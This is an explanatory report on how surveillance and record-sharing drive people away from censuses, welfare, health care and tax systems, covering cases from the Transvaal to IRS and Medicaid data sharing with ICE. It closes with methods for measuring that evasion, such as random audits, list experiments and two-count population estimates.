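The ages of the missing people support neither side completely. According to the University of Warwick's *Undercount in the 1991 Census*, they were concentrated among young men, young children and very elderly women. Young men had a motive to hide from the poll tax, but they are also hard to count without one. Young children didn't owe the tax, though a parent avoiding it might have left the whole family off the form. That explanation is less plausible for very elderly women.

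The tax registers also had a gap. They listed 1.26 million fewer people than the estimated adult population, and a minister attributed most of the difference to exemptions (Hansard, 1991). At least 870,000 people were exempt, so evasion, clerical errors, other exemptions and mistakes in the population estimate accounted for at most 390,000. An official who treated the whole gap as evasion would have been wrong about more than two-thirds of it.

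In 1993, the government replaced the poll tax with a tax on homes. After it announced that the poll tax would end, people were expected to return to the electoral roll. But the census couldn't be repeated to count the residents it had missed, and councils feared they would lose grants as a result.

### The American citizenship question

In March 2018 the American government announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person in a household was a citizen. WCBE reported that Census Bureau researchers had suggested the question would deter at least 9 million people from sending in their own answers. The Supreme Court blocked the question in June 2019, while the Bureau was still testing it.

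For that test, the Bureau sent census forms to 480,000 randomly chosen addresses, half with the citizenship question and half without. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2019 Census Test Report* found a response rate of 51.5 per cent with the question and 52.0 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate was measurably lower with the question in some places, such as neighbourhoods where more than 49.1 per cent of residents were Hispanic.

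In *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, Brown and Heggeness (2024) re-examined the same test. Neighbourhood averages mix citizens with noncitizens, so they linked each address to government records showing who probably lived there. They looked especially at households in which someone had an ITIN, a tax number for noncitizens who owe tax but can't get a Social Security number. The researchers didn't know these people's legal status.

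In those households, the question reduced the response rate by 11 per cent, from 27.5 to about 24.4 per cent. This was the largest fall in any group, but such households made up only 2.4 per cent of the sample, so it would lower the national rate by just 0.07 percentage points, too little to notice in a headline figure. An overseer who reads only the average could approve a question that makes the people it affects most less likely to respond.

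Many people who responded also withheld some information. The first group in the table is households whose members are all American-born, white and non-Hispanic.

| | All American-born, white and non-Hispanic | At least one ITIN holder |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the form without the question | 70.4% | 27.5% |
| Stopped the online form at the citizenship question | 0.14% | 1.6% |
| Gave incomplete citizenship answers on a mailed form | 2.8% | 15.9% |

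People filling in the form online first stated how many people lived in the household and then described each one. When the form included the citizenship question, the average number of people counted but not described rose by 36 per cent, from a low base, and abandoned online forms rose by 54 per cent. A household that lists three of its four members still counts as a response, so a rise in omissions can go unnoticed if the Bureau monitors only response rates.

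People may have been more afraid than the test showed. It had little news coverage, and the government dropped the question partway through. The 2018 announcement may also have frightened some people enough to ignore both versions of the form. The records also exclude noncitizens with neither a Social Security number nor an ITIN, who may be the most afraid. But surveys that asked people what they would do predicted much larger effects. In one that Brown and Heggeness cite, undocumented immigrants were 55 percentage points less likely to say they would take part if the form asked about citizenship. Such answers, given a year or two before the form arrives, are a poor guide to how people will respond to it.

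The test also left out census takers' visits to households that don't respond. The Bureau concluded that its planned staffing could have handled the extra visits, which answers the concern about cost. But a census taker at the door may not persuade a family to mention an uncle it has already left off the form.

The 2020 form didn't ask about citizenship, but the census missed about one in 20 Hispanic people, according to Roll Call's *2020 census undercounted Black people, Latinos, Native Americans* (2022). The long public argument over the question may have contributed, but the pandemic also made counting harder, and nobody has separated the two effects.

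### The 2026 test and the proposed rule

The U.S. Census Bureau tested its methods for the 2030 census from May to August 2026 in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina, after cutting the planned sites from six to two. It invited 81,000 households in Huntsville and 73,600 in Spartanburg to respond online, in English only (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). Instead of the usual short form, it used a survey that takes about 40 minutes and asks about citizenship.

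In *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city*, Schneider (2026) collected residents' comments from a neighbourhood website, some of them suspicious. One woman wrote that her mortgage payment wasn't "any of their business", and a man warned his neighbours that scammers were at work. Others urged people to take part because census figures decide how much federal money a community gets. Most of the complaints Schneider quotes were about money, health and the point of holding a test at all. People who are afraid to reveal their immigration status are unlikely to say so on a public website, so the comments are weak evidence about the citizenship question either way.

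When Schneider asked for the response rates in September, the Bureau didn't reply. Even if it publishes them, they won't show how the citizenship question affected responses. Every household received the same long form, so a low rate could equally be due to the form's length, the lack of a paper version or the language. The 2019 test was more useful because half the addresses received a form that differed from the other half's by a single question.

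The choice of cities is another weakness. Noncitizens make up 2.9 per cent of Huntsville's residents and 4.2 per cent of Spartanburg's, compared with 6.8 per cent nationally, according to CEPR's *Who Trump's Census Changes Could Leave Uncounted*. The places the Bureau dropped include Presidio County in Texas, where only 27.4 per cent of households responded on their own in 2020. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, suspects that the government intends to undercount immigrants. Whatever the motive, a test that leaves out the hardest places to count can't show how well a census would work there.

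While delivering mail in Spartanburg, 20 postal workers visited households that hadn't responded to the 2026 Census Test. In June, supervisors couldn't read these workers' case notes to check the quality of the data, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026). Without the notes, supervisors might not be able to tell whether an incomplete answer came from a wary resident or a hurried postal worker.

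In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a rule for the 2030 census that would leave noncitizens without green cards out of the count that allocates seats in Congress. According to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), the rule would also use tax records such as wage statements to help determine where people live, and drop questions on race and ethnicity. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights group, points out that the Bureau also asked for views on a possible question about legal status.

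The government argues that the census's only constitutional purpose is to divide seats among the states, and that the government has wide discretion over whom to count where. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) cites a 1992 Supreme Court decision that residence can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". Several states have sued over the current practice of counting people in the country illegally. Opponents reply that the Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each State", which the Bureau has so far taken to include everyone living there. MALDEF adds that the rule would worsen the undercount of Latinos.

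Whichever side is right about the law, the rule would give people a new reason to avoid the census, because the Bureau can't exclude people by immigration status without finding out their status. It could get this from other agencies' records instead of asking, much as the Dutch stopped asking, but that may not reassure a family that fears deportation.

The public filed 149,928 comments by 2 November, most of them opposed to the proposal, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), which campaigns against it. The commenters chose to write in, so this shows strong opposition but doesn't predict how many people will refuse the form. The Bureau has to send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the exact questions a year later, which leaves time for another randomised test like the one in 2019.

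### The Transvaal: refusing to give fingerprints

In 1906 the Transvaal, a British colony in southern Africa, published a draft law that required Asian residents aged eight and over to register, give their fingerprints and carry a certificate. Indians saw this as treating their whole community as criminals, and many feared it was a step towards driving them out. That September, a lawyer named Mohandas Gandhi helped organise a meeting in Johannesburg where about 3,000 people pledged to go to prison rather than comply.

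The law took effect the next year. By the end of November 1907, only about 500 of the colony's roughly 13,000 Indians had registered. The refusal was public and its reasons were well known, so hardly any official could have mistaken it for forgetfulness or a technical fault.

The government began to jail the leaders, then negotiated. In January 1908 Gandhi and Jan Smuts, the minister responsible, agreed that Indians would register voluntarily. Gandhi believed that Smuts had promised to repeal the law in return. Gandhi then urged people to give the fingerprints he had been asking them to withhold, and most registered. Some of his followers felt betrayed, and one group beat him badly on his way to the registration office.

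The information requested had barely changed, but people now gave it by agreement rather than under threat. The agreement collapsed when Smuts didn't repeal the law, and in August 1908 protesters burned more than 2,000 registration certificates. Burning them couldn't remove the protesters' fingerprints from the government's files. People have far more bargaining power before they enrol in a biometric scheme than afterwards, so an overseer has reason to settle the limits on the scheme's use before anyone enrols.

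### Jharkhand: fingerprints and food rations

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. In the state of Jharkhand, the government wanted to use it to stop theft from a programme that sells subsidised food through local ration shops. Some of the food never reached the households it was meant for, a loss officials call leakage. A member of the household would confirm their identity on a scanner before collecting the ration.

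*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which some areas received the scanners earlier than others. The areas covered had 15 million beneficiaries. The requirement alone didn't reduce leakage, and it slightly increased the time and money an average household spent collecting its food. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received 10 per cent less.

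The scanners may have failed to reduce theft because they confirmed that someone from the household had come to the shop, but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over. He could scan a woman's finger, record 25 kilograms and give her 22.

The state later began using the scanners' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kilograms a month and its records show 800 sold. It should have 200 left, so the state sends only 800 the next month. An honest shopkeeper can still serve everyone, but one who sold the 200 kilograms on the black market has only 800 to hand out, so his customers go short unless he buys some back.

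Leakage fell sharply after this second reform, but so did the amount of food that households received. The researchers didn't randomise the timing of the reform, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on the scanners. The drop in leakage is still a serious argument for monitoring, because the state stopped paying for a large amount of stolen grain. But the reform also shows that a penalty aimed at shopkeepers can hurt their customers. The state suspended it after a few months.

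### Separating evasion from failure

An uncollected ration looks much the same in the state's accounts whether the biometric scanner blocked a fraudulent claim or wrongly rejected an eligible family.

| What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A shopkeeper had been claiming grain on a dead man's card | A visit finds nobody entitled to the ration |
| The scanner couldn't read a labourer's worn fingertips | The scanner's log shows failed attempts, and another form of ID confirms who he is |
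| The shop had no network connection | Many households fail on the same day |
| A family never linked its Aadhaar number | The family exists and is entitled |
| A family stayed away because it distrusted the system | Someone whom the family trusts asks them |

Only the first case is fraud. The last is withdrawal, and in the other three the system failed people. Suppose 1,000 cards go unused after the scanners arrive, and inspectors visit a random 100 of those households. If they find 30 false cards and 70 eligible families, the state has probably stopped about 300 frauds and cut off about 700 families, but it could truthfully report savings on all 1,000 cards.

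The operator should therefore record why each attempt failed and whether the person eventually received the benefit. It should also let people prove their identity in another way on the same day. This reopens a route for fraud, since a shopkeeper could falsely claim that the scanner had failed. But inspectors can easily spot a shop that reports far more failures than its neighbours, whereas there is almost no record of a family that gives up after three wasted trips.

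### Attendance monitoring in India

When the monitored people work for the state, their managers can help them evade. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes such a case in Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, where nurses at government health centres were often absent. A charity gave some centres date-and-time stamping machines, which nurses used to prove they were at work. The district government promised to cut the pay of the nurses who were absent most often.

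At first attendance rose a great deal, which showed that nurses responded to the expected penalty. But within months the health administration was approving more and more "exempt days", when a nurse supposedly had duties elsewhere and wasn't counted as absent. After a year and a half the programme had no effect on attendance. Managers could excuse any absence the machine recorded, so the nurses didn't need to defeat it. An overseer who tracked only unexcused absences could have thought the programme was still working.

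Karnataka's state government itself proposed fingerprint readers for its rural clinics. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2014) evaluated the readers at clinics chosen at random. Attendance among medical staff rose by 15 per cent, mostly because nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians came to work more often. Doctors' attendance barely changed. Babies in the areas with readers were 26 per cent less likely to have a low birth weight, a considerable benefit if the monitoring caused it.

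Patients also shifted away from the monitored clinics, with more women giving birth in larger public hospitals and private ones, which had no readers. Clinic staff, now present more often, may have referred difficult cases to better-equipped hospitals, which would be good care. Dhaliwal and Hanna also consider a worse explanation, that some staff steered women to their own private practices or kept payments owed to the women. Officials at every level were reluctant to use the attendance data to discipline anyone, partly because they feared conflict with staff who were hard to recruit.

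Local supervisors in India's rural jobs scheme, which guaranteed households paid manual work, had to upload two photographs a day through a phone app that recorded the time and place. This was meant to stop anyone claiming wages for workers who weren't there. In July 2025 the Ministry of Rural Development told the states that people were misusing the app. Supervisors had uploaded irrelevant pictures and photographs of other photographs. Sometimes the number of people in the picture didn't match the number on the attendance list, or the same workers appeared on several lists.

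The ministry responded by ordering local officials to check every photograph and more senior officials to check samples. Image-matching software could help by finding duplicates, but it can't tell whether the people in a new photograph worked or only posed for it. A missing photograph doesn't prove that someone didn't work, either. Workers complained that when the app or the phone network failed, they could lose a day's pay for work they had done. Stricter checks would make that more likely unless workers had another way to prove they were there.

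## Anticipating withdrawal when service records are used for enforcement

Families in Jharkhand put up with unreliable scanners because they needed the food. But people may give up even a service they need if its records could lead to something worse than losing it, such as a relative's deportation. Far more people can stay away from a clinic than can give it a false name, because staying away is lawful and takes no skill, while giving a false name takes nerve and may be a crime.

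Many of the people who stay away have nothing to hide themselves. *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, a brief from UCLA's Latino policy institute (LPPI), reports that about 70 per cent of undocumented immigrants in the United States live with citizens or lawful residents. If a citizen child lives with her undocumented father, a clinic that records her address also records his.

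Suppose an immigration agency gains access to the records of an invented clinic with 10,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | Share who stop coming | Number who stop coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the agency is looking for | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| People who live with them | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 3% | 240 |

The agency isn't looking for 540 of the 740 patients the clinic loses. Those 540 each had less reason to leave than a wanted person did, but they make up most of the loss because the clinic had many more patients like them to begin with. Real percentages are hard to find because people who avoid records leave little data about themselves.

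### Brayne's study of system avoidance

Between 1997 and 2006, American police arrested more than 10,000 people with outstanding warrants by calling them in to food stamp offices, sometimes with the promise of a bonus. Other welfare recipients avoided banks because they feared officials could see their transactions, even in states that didn't ask for bank records. *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014), which introduced the term "system avoidance", describes both cases and then tests for this kind of avoidance in national data.

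Brayne used two long-running surveys of young Americans. The main one, Add Health, had 15,170 respondents aged 18 to 26 in the round she relied on most. The other, NLSY97, had 8,984 (the abstract gives 8,894, apparently with two digits swapped). Nearly a fifth of the Add Health respondents had had some contact with the criminal justice system: 8.5 per cent had been stopped by police but never arrested, 5.1 per cent had been arrested but never convicted, 4.7 per cent had been convicted but not locked up, and 1.2 per cent had been to prison or jail.

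She compared two kinds of institution. Hospitals, banks, schools and employers routinely keep formal records, whereas volunteer and religious groups mostly don't have to. If people who get into trouble with the police are less inclined to take part in anything, they should be missing from both kinds. If they are avoiding records, they should be missing only from the institutions that routinely keep them.

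The results fit the second explanation. Brayne adjusted for education, race and other background, and for behaviour such as drug use, theft and gang membership. After these adjustments, people with any criminal justice contact had 31 per cent higher odds of going without medical care they thought they needed and of being neither in school nor in work, and 19 per cent higher odds of having no bank account. They were about as likely as anyone else to volunteer or join in religious activities.

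Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these effects are smaller than they sound. Brayne also gives the effects as percentages, but these don't match the odds. She reports that, other things being equal, 22 per cent of people without contact and 30 per cent of those with contact went without needed care. Raising the odds by 31 per cent from a base of 22 per cent gives only 27 per cent. Her figures for having no bank account (26 and 34 per cent) and for being out of school and work (9 and 14 per cent) are also further apart than the odds imply, which is about 29 and 11.5 per cent for people with contact. A cautious forecaster would use the smaller effects implied by the odds.

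She also ran two stricter comparisons. One matched people who had at least been arrested with others of similar background and behaviour. The other followed the same people over time, which removes the influence of traits that stay constant.

| Outcome | Arrested, convicted or jailed | Matched comparison group | Change in odds when the same person gains a record of arrest or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
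| Went without needed medical care | 32.1% | 28.2% | +48% |
| No bank account | 41.0% | 30.1% | +90% |
| Not in school or work | 15.7% | 12.6% | +41% (work only) |
| Did not volunteer | 74.8% | 75.3% | no clear change |
| No religious group activities | 83.7% | 81.8% | no clear change |

Brayne expected deeper involvement with the criminal justice system to lead to more avoidance, but the evidence for this was weak. People whom the police had only stopped had 33 per cent higher odds of going without medical care, the same increase as for people with convictions. But they were no less likely than others to have a bank account. Even brief contact with a monitoring system might therefore deter some people from seeing a doctor, without affecting everything else they do.

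### Other explanations for the same pattern

None of the questions Brayne analysed, including the medical one, asked people whether they were afraid of records. She infers this fear from where people were absent, but they might have stayed away for another reason.

Employers often reject applicants with a criminal record, which can make those applicants look as if they were avoiding work. Rejection is a less likely explanation with banks, which can generally refuse an account only over a fraud conviction, and with doctors, who can't refuse care because of an arrest. The medical result is therefore better evidence of avoidance than the job result. But someone who becomes addicted, loses his home and gets arrested in the same year may stop seeing a doctor for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Brayne got similar results when she allowed for drug and alcohol use, but no survey records every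 such change in a person's life.

The comparison with volunteering has problems too. The question covered "community service", so some people may have counted court-ordered work. Police contact may also make people more active in public life. *Race, space, and surveillance* (Remster and Kramer, 2018) used the same Add Health survey and found that low-level contact was associated with more activism among all men. Among men with criminal justice contact, men of colour were also more likely to volunteer than white men. The paper found avoidance among men of every group, whereas earlier accounts had presented it as a response of black and Latino men in segregated neighbourhoods.

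Anger at the police could lead some people to volunteer while general disengagement leads others to stop. If the two effects cancelled out, volunteering would look unaffected, and the comparison would no longer rule out that people with police contact take less part in everything. For an overseer, the finding also means that the same programme may reduce clinic visits and increase attendance at public meetings.

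### Section 6103 and the agreement of April 2025

Immigrants in the United States owe tax whatever their legal status, and those without a Social Security number can file with an ITIN. A law called Section 6103 gave them some reason to feel safe filing. After Watergate exposed abuses of tax information under President Nixon, Congress used this law to bar the IRS from sharing tax information with other agencies unless they met strict conditions.

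One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In April 2025, the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception to help find immigrants. ICE, the department's enforcement agency, would supply an address for each person, and the IRS would check it against its own files, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Improperly Shares Immigrants’ Data with ICE* (2026). Requiring an address first makes it harder to search tax records without a specific person in mind, and helps the IRS avoid confusing two people with the same name.

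ICE then asked for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The automated procedure accepted a request if the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, even if the number wasn't a real ZIP code (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The IRS found matches for 47,289 people, or 3.7 per cent of the requests, and gave ICE their records.

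In February 2026 an IRS official admitted in a sworn statement that the agency had supplied addresses in cases where ICE's own information was incomplete. She put these at less than 5 per cent of the matches, or fewer than about 2,400 people. Later that month a federal judge said that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times (Farrell, 2026, *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*), which is about nine in ten of the matches.

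The difference probably comes from what each side counted as a violation. According to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026), the IRS released addresses without checking whether ICE's requests met the legal conditions, and only some of these cases involved clearly deficient addresses. An overseer who asks an agency how many records it disclosed improperly should therefore also ask what it checked.

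### Two appeals rulings that seem to conflict

In February 2026, in a case brought by immigrant groups, the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to block the agreement. The court held that Section 6103 plainly lets the IRS disclose an address when it receives a valid request. On 8 September 2026, in a different case, the same court upheld a November 2025 order that had stopped the sharing.

Both rulings can be right, because the February case was about what the law allows and the September case was about what the IRS did. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote in September that the procedure handled millions of records "without any individual review", and that its most egregious failure was not requiring a real address. She called the government's argument that the order hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Because the case hasn't finished, the September decision found only that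 the sharing is likely unlawful, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

The Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which had supported the challenge in court, said the ban remained in place after the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* reported that a Massachusetts judge had also temporarily blocked address sharing in February. The appeals court warned that officials who wilfully break Section 6103 face "steep civil and criminal consequences", quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

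A narrower form of sharing could still be lawful. If ICE supplied a genuine address and met the other conditions for each person, the IRS would have to respond, so taxpayers can't assume the courts have stopped the sharing for good. The ban also doesn't undo the 47,289 matches, although Homeland Security has promised not to look at or act on the records while the order stands.

### Whether immigrants have stopped filing tax returns

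In early 2026, tax professionals told Bloomberg Government that more immigrant families were considering not filing tax returns. They cited fear of deportation and new Treasury limits on tax benefits, which would discourage filing even without that fear. Tax preparers also can't tell whether a client who doesn't come back has stopped filing, gone to a competitor or left the country.

The lawyer for the groups that sued similarly argued that the policy's effect on clients had left one organisation unable to provide its core services, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*. The court agreed that the groups had a right to sue, but that finding doesn't require an estimate of how many taxpayers stayed away.

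An official count would be much better evidence. The IRS could publish the number of returns filed with ITINs by the same date each year, alongside the number filed with Social Security numbers. A drop only in ITIN returns would at least rule out causes that affect all filers. It still wouldn't distinguish people who stopped filing out of fear from those who lost a tax credit or moved abroad.

Forecasts of the lost revenue are even less certain. The Budget Lab at Yale, an economic policy research group, estimated a possible loss of $147 billion to $479 billion over ten years. The range depends on assumptions about how many people will stop paying, not on a count of people who have stopped. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy estimated that undocumented immigrants paid nearly $100 billion in federal, state and local taxes in 2022. If they would otherwise have kept paying that much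 each year, the loss would equal about 15 to 48 per cent of their payments over the decade. This comparison is rough because payments might otherwise have grown and federal taxes are only part of the $100 billion.

Losses near the top of that range would probably require people to do more than stop filing tax returns. Employers usually deduct tax from wages, so a cleaner on a payroll who doesn't file has already paid most of what she owes and may only lose a refund. The government loses much more if she moves to cash work. Brayne cites research suggesting that some fathers made a similar move in the 1990s, leaving formal jobs for underground ones because they feared detection after Congress linked child support records with public assistance records. An overseer reading a revenue forecast should check whether it is based on missing tax returns, moves into informal work, or both.

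### The government's case for using Medicaid records

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Undocumented immigrants can't enrol in the federal programme, but it pays hospitals for some of their emergency care, and a few states use their own money to give them fuller coverage. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, used to promise on its website that it wouldn't use people's immigration status for enforcement. But in June 2025 it began sharing patient data with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

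The government explained its reasons that November in the Federal Register's *Notice of Medicaid Information Sharing* (2025). Under a 1952 law, federal records of the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to immigration authorities. Noncitizens must also report their addresses to those authorities, so the government argued that they had no right to keep them from ICE. In its view, the old promise reflected ICE's choice not to ask for the data, which ICE was free to reverse.

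The notice adds that Medicaid data are accurate and would improve enforcement. This is a serious argument, since an agent with an up-to-date address is less likely to knock on the wrong family's door. States and health providers had objected that frightened patients would go without care, harming public health. The government replied that Congress created both the emergency coverage and the duty to share data, so any conflict between them was part of the scheme Congress had chosen.

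All this may settle whether patients were entitled to rely on the promise, but not whether they will come back to the clinic after the government has broken it. The notice doesn't estimate how many people would leave Medicaid or how many more people ICE would find, and an overseer would need both numbers to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had raised much the same concern three months earlier. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) found nothing "categorically unlawful" about giving immigration authorities such data. But the agencies seemed not to have considered the disruption to Medicaid, or whether addresses alone would be enough. CMS appeared to have given ICE access to everything it held on every patient in the country, including citizens.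 Chhabria barred the use of data from the 20 states that had sued until the agencies had thought the policy through.

After the government published its reasons, the judge allowed some of the sharing. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) described this as a win for the administration. By then 22 states were suing. For those states, the order allowed the government to share only basic details, such as addresses and birth dates, and only for people who were in the country unlawfully. It did not restrict sharing of other states' data.

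### Where the Medicaid files went

This order may have asked for something the data can't provide. The version of the Medicaid database that researchers use has no field identifying undocumented people, according to *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. The nearest category, people eligible only for emergency care, also includes some lawful immigrants, such as green card holders in their first five years. Researchers' records are also nearly two years old, so some people will have gained legal status since. CMS may have better data, but KFF doubted that CMS could separate undocumented people from lawful immigrants.

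On 7 January 2026, nine days after the ruling, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. CMS then mistakenly sent the January file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it had deleted the file, but a wider search the next day found that half a dozen users still had copies. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that staff had found every version.

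These details come from NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), which reports that ICE had also passed the January file to Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. ELITE is the clearest known example of an analytical tool that could use service records on a large scale. NPR did not report that ELITE ever used the Medicaid file, and Palantir says it purged the data on the government's instructions. When the states asked for proof that contractors had deleted the data, federal officials replied that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there.

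The tax matching was a simpler tool, and nothing in the court record suggests that it needed AI. Its faults came from running a crude check 1.28 million times. More capable software could have detected a false ZIP code, but it could also have guessed which person ICE meant when the address was missing, which would have defeated the purpose of requiring an address.

In September 2026 Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to agree on how to treat people with temporary protection from deportation. The same month a judge in New York refused to block a wider plan to share aid recipients' data with other agencies, including Homeland Security. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that the nonprofits behind that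 case hadn't shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. People who use several public services may therefore have different protection for each, and few are likely to know which protection applies to which service.

### California's fall of 70,000 enrollees

California is one of the states that pay for fuller coverage. In mid-2025, nearly 1.45 million adults, most of them undocumented, were enrolled in the part of its Medicaid programme that it had opened to people regardless of immigration status. Enrolment in that part fell by about 70,000 over the second half of the year. UCLA LPPI divided the fall into three parts.

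| Part of the fall | People | Share | How UCLA LPPI estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trend | 33,400 | 48% | Applied the 2.3% fall among other adults in the state's programme |
| Possible arrests | 13,700 | 20% | Counted ICE arrests of people who might have been eligible |
| Unexplained | 22,900 | 33% | Subtracted the other two parts from the total |

The researchers call the unexplained part of the decline consistent with a "chilling effect", which here means withdrawal from a public service. The timing supports this reading, because enrolment had been rising until the middle of the year and began to fall soon after immigration arrests in California more than tripled. The researchers also used a deliberately high estimate for the part due to arrests, assuming that everyone arrested who might have been eligible was enrolled. If only half of them were, the unexplained part would rise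 to nearly 30,000.

But a number obtained by subtraction includes the effects of everything the researchers didn't measure. In May 2025 the governor proposed closing the programme to new enrolment by undocumented adults starting in 2026, which may have led some people to think it had already closed. Rising wages may have made others ineligible, and the two groups may have had to renew their coverage at different times of year. Some people will have left California or the United States without being arrested. Those departures are different from a sick person avoiding a doctor, and supporters of the enforcement policy might count them as a success.

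The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. In the first half of 2025, enrolment grew by 1.9 per cent in the expanded programme and fell by 1.3 per cent among other adults. If that gap of 3.2 percentage points had continued, the expanded programme would have grown by 0.9 per cent in the second half, and the unexplained loss would be about 69,000 people instead of 22,900. But the growth may have been about to end anyway as the programme ran out of new people to enrol. An additional fall of 1.6 per cent from an unrelated cause would account for all 22,900.

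The figures by ethnicity don't show whether fear or an administrative cause reduced enrolment. Among enrollees aged 26 to 49, the only ages for which the state publishes these figures, enrolment fell by 5.5 per cent for Latinos and 6.0 per cent for everyone else. Fear could explain both declines, because undocumented people of any background had reason to be afraid, but so could an administrative cause that affected everyone.

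Surveys make it more plausible that fear is part of the explanation. KFF and the New York Times found in 2025 that 51 per cent of immigrant adults were at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might pass their information to immigration authorities. Fourteen per cent of immigrant adults, and 48 per cent of those who were probably undocumented, said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries. The avoidance figures include relatives' behaviour as well as the respondent's own, and the most frightened people may not answer surveys.

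Even if fear explains most of the 22,900, the data can't show what people were afraid of, because the sharing of Medicaid records and the surge in arrests both began in June 2025. A firewall around the records might bring back people who fear that ICE will read their files, but it won't help people who fear meeting an agent on the way to the clinic.

Legal protection alone may not reassure people quickly. From 12 August until the end of December, Chhabria's injunction prohibited immigration authorities from using California's Medicaid data for enforcement, but enrolment kept falling throughout those months. Some of the people who left may not have heard of the order, and others may not have believed that ICE would obey it.

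## Measuring evasion and the damage to data

UCLA's researchers couldn't explain why 22,900 people had left California's health programme. Some had probably withdrawn out of fear, while others had moved away or found better-paid work, but the records looked the same in every case. To tell these causes apart, an overseer needs information from a source that the people concerned have neither avoided nor altered. Four methods can provide it, though each misses some people.

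### Random audits and independent sources

A random audit selects people by lottery, so looking innocent doesn't lower anyone's chance of being checked. This is why Denmark's random tax audits could estimate evasion among all taxpayers. An agency that investigates only the claims its software flags can't make such an estimate. If 60 per cent of the flagged claims turn out to be false, the agency has learned how often its flags are right, but nothing about the claims it paid without investigating.

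Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an agency checks 300 random claims and finds no fraud. If 1 per cent of its claims were false, 300 checks would still find none of them about one time in twenty. When every check is clean, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the highest plausible rate of fraud. An agency with a million claims could therefore have 10,000 fraudulent ones despite 300 clean checks. Random audits also draw only from names the agency already has, so they can't select a trader who never registered.

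The second method is to compare the operator's figure with an independent source. American surveys can't reach people who have left the country, but Mexico's employment survey asks people where they lived a year earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) used those answers to raise its estimate of how many people had moved to Mexico. The people who moved included a growing number born in the United States, mostly children who had probably moved with their Mexican-born parents.

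Two organisations can publish figures that come from the same source. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced that the number of unauthorised immigrants had fallen by 1.6 million, and said the figure came from its own records. But CBS News' *Have 1.6 million undocumented immigrants left the U.S. this year?* reports that the announcement included a chart from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that wants less immigration. The Center had estimated from a household survey that the immigrant population had fallen by 2.2 million, including 600,000 people with legal status and 1.6 million without it. The government's internal figures for the same six months showed nearly 150,000 deportations and 13,000 recorded voluntary departures.

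### Asking indirectly

People may lie to an interviewer about breaking the law. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing whether they did. Researchers randomly split a sample in half and show one half four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other half sees the same four plus "I left some income off my last tax return". Each person says how many of the statements are true of them, but not which. If the first half averages 2.10 and the second 2.25, about 15 per cent of people left income off their return.

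This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add noise. If answers have a standard deviation of one statement and each half contains 1,000 people, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of less than two points, although some would lie. List experiments are therefore poor at measuring rare offences.

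They also depend on people understanding and trusting the design. Someone for whom all five statements are true would reveal the secret by answering "five", so a nervous person may say "four". The lists also can't measure evasion among people who refuse the whole survey.

### Estimating a population from two counts

Dual-system estimation uses the overlap between two counts to estimate how many people both missed. Suppose officials count 900 people in a district, and a second, independent count finds 500, of whom 450, or 90 per cent, were also in the first. If the first count also found 90 per cent of everyone else, the district has 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 residents.

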